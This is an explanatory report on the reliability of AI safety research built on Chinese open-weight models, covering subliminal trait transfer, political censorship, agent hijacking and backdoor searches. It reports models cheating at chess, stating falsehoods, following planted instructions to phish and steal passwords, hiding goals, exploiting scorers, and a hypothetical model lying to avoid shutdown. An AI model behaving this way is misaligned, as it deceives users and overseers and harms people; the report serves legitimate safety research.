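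Later experiments have weakened this limit but not overturned it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the student's preference for the animal exceeded every control model's in 97% of runs, typically by 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, it did so in 14% of runs, typically by 2.5 points.

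*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between model families that safety researchers use. A Qwen2.5 model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, while a Llama student did so in a few percent.

Preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through lists of numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed to a different family through prose, even though the researchers had filtered out any mention of those preferences. This matters because the companies accused of distillation collected answers to real questions, not lists of numbers.

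More complex traits can also pass between models with the same base. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a Qwen teacher that they had steered into cheating at computer chess. The student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model. It learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than finished text. A company that collects answers from a commercial service gets mainly the text.

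The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it usually faded when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, although Tang and colleagues saw it when training all the weights.

For experiments on Qwen, hidden inheritance from Claude or GPT is therefore probably a smaller problem than open imitation of their answers. The risk of hidden inheritance is greater when researchers have one Qwen model write the training examples for another. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the hidden signal passed between two variants of OLMo 3, but not between model families. This risk is lower for the AuditBench models because Claude wrote their training demonstrations.

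### Political content rules

Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models reflect this on some subjects. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. It found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

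The language of the question can change the result a great deal. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. An English-language experiment might therefore miss most of the effect. The effect can also be stronger in English. Martin and colleagues found that R1 would not give the location of Tiananmen Square in English but did so in Chinese.

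*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) isolates the political effect by changing only one detail of a request. The Chinese-developed models refused much more often when an activity concerned China than when the same activity concerned a foreign or fictional country. They also refused more requests to mobilise people, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Researchers can use this design without knowing how the developer trained the model, which makes it useful for studying models with undisclosed training data.

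Researchers comparing models can mistake censorship for safety. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 models would write political content for influence campaigns. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those critical of China, although the criticisms also appear in mainstream reporting and human rights documents. The drop was less than 10 percentage points for ten of the 19 models. Someone who looked only at the overall compliance rate might credit DeepSeek V4 Flash with good judgement about disinformation.

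American and European models also avoid some political subjects. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures. Among the Western models, Google's Gemini refused most often, followed by Mistral. Replacing Qwen with a Western model therefore changes which subjects the model avoids.

Content rules should have little effect on most model organisms, which deal with matters far from Chinese politics, such as arithmetic, flattery or insecure code. Experiments on political persuasion need more care. For example, AuditBench's pro-Russian Qwen models may have started with different political tendencies from its Llama ones. Researchers can check this by asking the unaltered models the same questions.

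It is unclear whether a model distilled from a censored one inherits the censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research on R1 which found that it does. Other researchers tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and found that it told far fewer falsehoods about sensitive subjects than R1, possibly because it started as an uncensored Llama model. The answer may depend on the base model and the questions asked.

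### Censored models as test cases

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) were looking for models that conceal things without having been trained to do so for an experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, they argue that Chinese models are suitable because they are censored. Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge.

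The usual alternative is to train a model to keep a secret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes one that gives hints about a word it must never say. Its designers know the secret, but people can sometimes guess it from the hints. Casademunt and colleagues also worry that a behaviour added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to detect, or unlike anything that arises in a commercial model.

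They wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 of these for the final test. To establish the truth, they collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini's answers and had a Gemini model check them. They then tried various ways of getting two Qwen3 models to answer truthfully.

Showing the model examples of truthful answers and fine-tuning it to be honest about unrelated subjects were among the most reliable techniques for reducing falsehoods. The strongest techniques also worked on DeepSeek-R1 and a much larger Qwen3.5 model, though none eliminated the falsehoods. When the researchers prompted a censored model to classify its own answers as true or false, it did so almost as accurately as an uncensored model.

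The models' origin is an advantage for this study because no American company would have to share a deceptive model, and anyone can repeat the tests on the public weights. The results still don't show how often Qwen3 lies in general, because the researchers chose questions that it answered badly. They also don't establish that the same techniques would work on Claude or GPT, which might conceal information for different reasons.

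### Hijacked agents and weak safeguards

CAISI defines agent hijacking as placing malicious instructions in the emails, websites or files that an AI agent reads, to divert it from its task. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation found that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model in the test, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those based on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

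If DeepSeek follows almost any instruction, making it misbehave in an experiment where it serves as a proxy is weak evidence that a better-protected model would do the same.

Country of origin is only one possible explanation for the difference between the American and DeepSeek models in CAISI's evaluation, because three of the four American models were proprietary and all the DeepSeek models had open weights. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was also much less safe than the proprietary models it tested. Attackers who hid instructions in the agent's working material succeeded against gpt-oss-120b in about a third of attempts.

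Chinese models also differ in safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Huawei, ranked 32 open models by how well they resisted attempts to get past their safeguards. The three safest were OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and a Qwen3 model from Alibaba. A result about DeepSeek R1 is therefore weak evidence about Qwen.

### Insecure code for Tibet

The security company CrowdStrike had R1 write code for 50 tasks, adding irrelevant details to some prompts about who the code was for and where the customer was based. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports serious vulnerabilities in 19% of answers without such details and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full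 answer. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers can explain the results.

The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of details, with 250 answers for each, so the rise is about 20 extra flawed answers in one combination. Another model graded the code, and its grades were 91% accurate on the 85 answers that a person also checked. The overall pattern is more convincing, since mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code.

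CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage anyone's code. It suggests that political training may have given these names negative associations, which then spread to unrelated tasks. This would be an unintended case of emergent misalignment, the effect that Betley's team produced deliberately. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

CrowdStrike found the same biases, often in more extreme form, in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model Casademunt and colleagues had rejected because it told too few falsehoods. The two results are compatible because CrowdStrike's concerns code and the other concerns facts. Together they show that a model can tell few falsehoods on political questions and still show political bias elsewhere.

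### The search for backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that HiddenLayer's analysis of R1 found no country-specific backdoors or vulnerabilities. In HiddenLayer's own January 2025 post, which is more limited, Martin and colleagues found nothing overtly malicious in the code in DeepSeek's official repository, but warned that DeepSeek could change the files later and that other people's versions might be less safe. A second HiddenLayer post, *DeepSeek-R1 Architecture* (Evans, 2025), showed that R1's structure matches DeepSeek's description of it.

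Checking a model's code and structure can't rule out a backdoor learned in training, because it exists only in the values of the weights. To find one, a tester generally has to try the right trigger or know what to look for inside the model. According to a Rest of World report summarised in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model by August 2026. This is mildly reassuring because many people have tested these models, but a well-made backdoor would be hard to find in a model from any country.

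An undiscovered backdoor affects a safety experiment only if the test prompts happen to trigger it. Further training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, so the altered model would probably have the same one as the original. A researcher who compares the two would then see its effects in both.

### Which claims depend on origin?

Suppose a team fine-tunes Qwen2.5 on insecure code and the model starts giving harmful answers. The original and fine-tuned models have the same developer, earlier training data and content rules, so none of these can by itself explain the difference. Comparing the model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code gives stronger evidence that the insecure code caused the change. If the claim is only that such training can misalign a language model, one well-run experiment on one model is enough, whatever its origin.

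It is less certain that the effect would be the same size in another model. If Giordani is right that training on insecure code weakens earlier safety training, the result depends on how much safety training the model had and how robust that training was. The team can report how much Qwen2.5 changed, but should not expect the same figure for Claude.

A model's origin matters more in tests of auditing methods, because a technique that uncovers a hidden goal in one model may fail on another. Differences in training between any two developers can cause such a failure, even if neither is Chinese. Two techniques that worked on Anthropic's deceptive model largely failed on Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama copy of it, and both models are American.

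Claims about how common a behaviour is depend heavily on the choice of models. A survey of ten models may look broad even if half of them descend from Qwen, and their names don't always show this. In *Models don’t have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that 27 of the 46 Nvidia Nemotron models they examined were built on Qwen weights. These 27 also behaved more like Qwen in tests than chance would predict. A survey that counted them as American models independent of Qwen would be wrong about their independence.

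Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because the models differ in more than origin. If DeepSeek behaves worse than Claude, the cause could be its origin, its open weights, its age or its developer's budget. To draw conclusions about Chinese models in general, a researcher would need to compare several models from each country, matched for size and release date, and separate political refusals from other refusals.

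Experiments on Qwen alone can't establish how GPT or Claude behaves. Results from several unrelated model families help, but a test on the proprietary model itself is much better evidence. Betley's team tested GPT-4o, and Chen and colleagues tested Claude. Without such a test, a paper on Qwen can show only that a risk is plausible in Western models.

Undisclosed distillation most weakens the claim that a behaviour arose by itself. If an unaltered Qwen3.5 model lied to avoid being shut down, it might have learned to do so from Claude's answers or from stories about AI on the web, so the result would not show that capable models develop this tendency on their own. Even testing a raw version would not settle where the behaviour came from, because raw models also learn from AI-written text.

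A researcher who replaces Qwen with Llama or Gemma avoids China's content rules but still can't tell which of the model's habits came from another AI, because Meta and Google don't publish their full training data either. Chang and colleagues used Google's and Meta's models for comparison because they have no documented Qwen ancestry, but did not treat their independence as proven. American developers also distil their own models. Google has trained small Gemma models on a larger model's probabilities, and Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. Researchers can look for the source of a model's habits only if its training data is published, as OLMo's is.

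## Could safety research move to other models?

Safety researchers could replace Qwen more easily in late 2026 than a year earlier, because Google and Meta now publish models of similar size and ability under Apache 2.0. The tools, model organisms and results that others have already built on particular weights are harder to replace. Some groups may have to switch models anyway, since China is deciding how tightly to control exports of AI models, and Western companies withdraw models too.

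### Possible Chinese limits on new releases

In early summer 2026, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Potkin (2026), in *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, reported for Reuters that the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. Potkin found a hint of how they might work in a May discussion among Chinese legal experts, who proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and no foreign release for the most sensitive.

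The formal proposal that followed on October 16 was milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The Ministry of Commerce's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), exempts anything already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The Qwen and DeepSeek weights that researchers use today should therefore be outside the controls.

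A new model needs more care. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who promised automatic licences for open-source releases, issued almost as soon as a company applies. But some models might not qualify. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes a social media account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that the rules would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. The same account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly.

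Companies had to start registering exports at once, although the public could comment on the proposal until November 15. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is still letting open models out but is making clear that it could stop them. Although the licences are automatic, the ministry could later take longer to issue them.

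The proposal treats hosted services more leniently than weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. If Beijing tightened the controls, foreigners might keep DeepSeek's chat service but lose its future weights, which safety researchers need.

China could still either support open-weight releases or restrict them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that one of the four points in Xi Jinping's July speech called for openness, and the next was about security and control. A total cut-off seems unlikely soon, given the promise of automatic licences. Delays, or an end to open releases of the largest models, seem more plausible.

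### What a cut-off would change

Laboratories could keep using Qwen weights they had already downloaded, even if Alibaba stopped distributing them. Apache 2.0 grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence, so Alibaba could not withdraw permission from researchers who follow the licence terms, and those researchers could keep sharing copies. A group that depends on one Qwen model should save the weights, the licence and a checksum (a short code that reveals whether a file has changed), because Alibaba's download page may not last.

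Researchers who use hosted models can lose access to them. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Potkin reports. Fable later became available again. Under a similar order, a developer could not have disabled weights that people had already downloaded.

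Downloaded models fall behind newer ones. Muse Glimmer, released 16 months after Llama 4 Maverick, scored more than twice as high on Artificial Analysis' index of model ability. If Alibaba stopped releasing models now, its current ones could look as outdated by spring 2028 as Maverick did then.

A model's age matters less for some experiments than for others. Groups still study emergent misalignment on Qwen2.5 because a two-year-old model can help show how fine-tuning changes a model. A group that wants to know whether today's proprietary models could conceal a goal over several days of work needs a proxy capable of such work, so a cut-off would affect that group first.

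### Withdrawn and promised Western models

The availability of Western models also changes. Meta has withdrawn Llama 3.1 70B from its own download process in favour of Llama 3.3 70B, which has a stricter use policy and no version without assistant training. To find out whether a 70-billion-parameter Llama learned a behaviour before that training, a researcher therefore still needs Llama 3.1.

The withdrawal does not end anyone's licence. Someone with a copy of Llama 3.1 may keep using it and pass it on with Meta's documents, so other sites can lawfully continue to host it. But anyone who downloads a copy from another uploader should check that the files match the original and that the uploader kept the right licence.

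Meta has also added to the supply of open-weight models. When it released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, it promised an open version of its much stronger Muse Spark 1.2, which Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported would "go open source". Meta released the weights on October 15 as Muse Spark Open, but under its custom Muse Model License rather than an open-source one. Unsloth's compressed copy, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, carries the same licence label.

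Muse Spark Open is a much closer match for proprietary systems than Muse Glimmer is. In August, Artificial Analysis scored the hosted Muse Spark 1.2 at 57. Meta gave the open version additional safety training before release, so it may not behave identically. A laboratory using it as a proxy for the hosted model should first compare the two models' refusals.

Few academic groups can retrain a model of this size. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 1.6 terabytes, so a laboratory would need at least 21 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each just to hold them. Meta says the model can run on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them, which implies a compressed copy. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announces software for fine-tuning the model, but groups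 would still need the hardware to run it.

### The main replacements

| Model family | Licence | Sizes, in parameters | Raw version | Training data published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Apache 2.0 | Phone-sized to 31 billion | Yes | No |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Apache 2.0 | 30 billion | None announced | No |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Muse Model License | 816 billion | None announced | No |
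| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | 20 and 120 billion | No | No |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Apache 2.0 | 7 and 32 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | Varies by model | Many | For some models | Partly |

Gemma 4 is the easiest substitute for Qwen in most experiments. It comes in several sizes and has base versions, which are two of the main reasons researchers chose Qwen. Muse Glimmer is stronger but comes in only one size, so researchers can't use it to test whether a behaviour increases with model size.

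Olmo 3 is the best choice for tracing a behaviour to its source. Artificial Analysis scores models for openness, including what developers disclose about data and methods. Muse Glimmer scored 44, the same as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Switching from either Chinese model to Muse Glimmer changes the developer but doesn't give a researcher more information about the training.

Researchers would need to check each Nemotron model separately, because Nvidia built many of them on Qwen weights. Some Nemotron models are also released under Nvidia's Open Model License, whose 2025 version ends a user's rights if they disable a safety guardrail without replacing it with a similar one. For a researcher who wants to remove refusals, that licence is no better than the Llama terms.

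Two other Western models arrived in the autumn of 2026. In late October the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. Most universities would find it as hard to retrain as Muse Spark Open. Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, so safety researchers have had only days to try it. Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI reports that it passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests.

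### How close are they to Qwen?

Three models of nearly the same size allow a fairly direct comparison. The index scores in the table come from Artificial Analysis in August 2026, and the rest come from the results Hugging Face published with Muse Glimmer.

| Test | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 35 | 30 | 38 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 76.0% | 66.6% | 77.2% |
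| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 83.5% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Successful attacks through hidden instructions (lower is better) | 28.4% | 25.6% | 40.3% |
| Privacy violations (lower is better) | 26.4% | 12.1% | 53.4% |

Qwen leads narrowly on the index, but the order depends on the test. Of the 22 tests of ability that Hugging Face lists, Muse Glimmer beats Qwen3.6 in 12 and loses in 10, so Constellation Research's claim that Muse Glimmer "outperforms" both rivals is too strong for Qwen. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, scored 36 on the index, one point above Muse Glimmer. Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index in late October, so these scores should not be compared with more recent ones.

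The last two rows matter more to safety researchers than the ranking. Qwen3.6 was considerably easier to hijack through hidden instructions than either American model, and it disclosed private information more often. A sound attack that works on Qwen may therefore fail on Gemma because Gemma resists it better. Muse Glimmer often guesses instead of declining to answer. On a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 82% for it and 49% for Qwen3.6. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. Such frequent guessing would make it harder for a researcher studying honesty to tell deliberate falsehoods from ordinary guesses.

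None of these gaps seems large enough to rule out Gemma 4 or Muse Glimmer as a proxy. For new projects that don't need to match earlier results, capability is now a weak reason to insist on Qwen.

### Work tied to particular weights

Established projects would lose more by switching to another model. Interpretability researchers often use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break the activity of one layer of a model into components people may be able to interpret. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, and later made a second collection for Gemma 3. Training the first collection took about 15% of the computing power used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

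An autoencoder trained on one model is of little use on another. The layers may differ in width, and even if they match, the same position in a layer represents something different. Researchers therefore can't simply attach the Gemma 2 collection to Gemma 4. Unless somebody pays to train the tools again, they have to choose between Gemma 4's better licence (Apache) and Gemma 2's better tools.

The same problem affects model organisms that researchers publish as adapters. A common kind of adapter leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. The addition is impossible if another model's table has different dimensions, and even if the dimensions match, BA encodes a change that was meaningful only in combination with the original W. Researchers therefore can't move AuditBench's 56 Llama 3.3 models to Muse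 Glimmer by copying files.

Researchers can recreate the model organisms from another model, because Sheshadri and colleagues published the training data, and text works with any model. They must then check that each new organism shows the hidden behaviour, denies it when asked, and has not acquired some other fault that gives it away. The original results also stop being a baseline. If a detection method finds the behaviour in 60% of attempts on the new model, compared with 40% on Llama 3.3, the method may have improved or the new organism may be easier to catch. The researchers have to run the older methods on the new model to tell the difference.

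Releasing the training data, test questions and grading instructions along with the weights makes it easier for anyone to move the research to another model later. AuditBench includes Qwen 3 versions, so auditing researchers already have one collection that covers a Western and a Chinese model family.

### Campaigns for Western open models

Some researchers want governments and companies to make switching unnecessary by funding better Western open models. The best-known campaign is the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), which Nathan Lambert launched in August 2025. It called for an American laboratory devoted to open models, with at least 10,000 leading graphics processors. Lambert argued that AI research depends on open models and that researchers build on the best ones available, so a country that stops producing them loses influence over the field.

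The same month, the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, to build fully open models for science. Although large for academic research, that sum is small for developing leading models. OLMo's downloads remain a tiny fraction of Qwen's, which is consistent with the difference in budget.

Companies have done more to increase supply, but it is hard to credit the campaign for this. Constellation Research attributes Meta's return to open weights to the rising cost of running AI and to customers who want control over their models. Commercial reasons can also lead a company to stop publishing weights, as Meta did between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer. Public funding would give researchers a steadier supply if it lasted longer than one grant.

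Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also wants American open models to lead, but he opposes restricting foreign ones because he thinks that would leave people with worse AI. In an essay that Constellation Research quotes, he argues that American developers face stricter limits on training data than their foreign rivals, and he asks the US government to protect distillation. Meta would benefit from both looser data limits and protected distillation. Easier distillation would probably give safety researchers stronger but less independent American proxies.

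### Repeating a result on two families

A research group can protect itself without waiting for better policy by repeating its main result on one Western and one Chinese model. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B are a sensible pair because they are close in size and have the same licence. If the effect appears in both, a reader has less reason to attribute it to either company's training data. If one model family later becomes unavailable, or an employer forbids it, the group can still use the other version of the experiment.

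The cost in computing power depends on the kind of training. Hugging Face gives practical minimums for Muse Glimmer, which should be similar for other models of about 30 billion parameters:

| Type of training | 80-gigabyte graphics processors |
|---|---|
| Adapter, trained on examples | 1 |
| All weights, trained on examples | 8 |
| Adapter, reinforcement learning | 1, but slow; 8 with a separate server for generating answers |
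| All weights, reinforcement learning | Usually more than 8 |

Memory explains most of the difference. The weights alone take about 60 gigabytes, and an adapter adds little to that. Training every weight by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also stores a correction for each weight and running averages of earlier corrections. For 30 billion parameters, that is roughly 480 gigabytes.

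Repeating adapter experiments on a second model family is cheap. If one training run takes six hours on one processor, and a study needs 20 runs to cover its control conditions and random variation, repeating the study takes 120 processor-hours, or $360 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Even the automated search by Chen and colleagues, with about 150 half-hour attempts per problem, would need only about 75 more processor-hours per problem on a second small model, plus the cost of running the AI agents. But a laboratory that uses reinforcement learning to train a model organism to exploit its scorer, as Anthropic did, might have to double a cost that already strains its budget.

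In small studies, researchers' time is likely to cost more than the hardware. A learning rate that works for Qwen may damage Gemma's performance or barely change the model, so researchers have to find new settings before comparing the two. They also have to read sample answers, since an automatic grader tuned to one model's style may misjudge another's. Groups can limit this work by exploring on one model family and repeating only the central comparison, with its main control, on the other.

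Disagreement between the two families is harder to interpret. If insecure code misaligns Qwen and leaves Gemma unchanged, the cause could be Gemma's safety training, its size, the settings or something in Qwen's data. Testing a third family, ideally OLMo, helps narrow down the cause. A group that lacks the resources to investigate should still publish both results, because a reader who sees only the Qwen result will expect it to hold more widely than it does.

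Not every paper needs a second model family, but one is most useful when a group publishes a model organism that others will build on for years, or a detection method that it expects to work on proprietary models. In those cases, the extra weeks at the start may save other laboratories from rebuilding the work when a licence, a government order or a discontinued model forces them to switch models.
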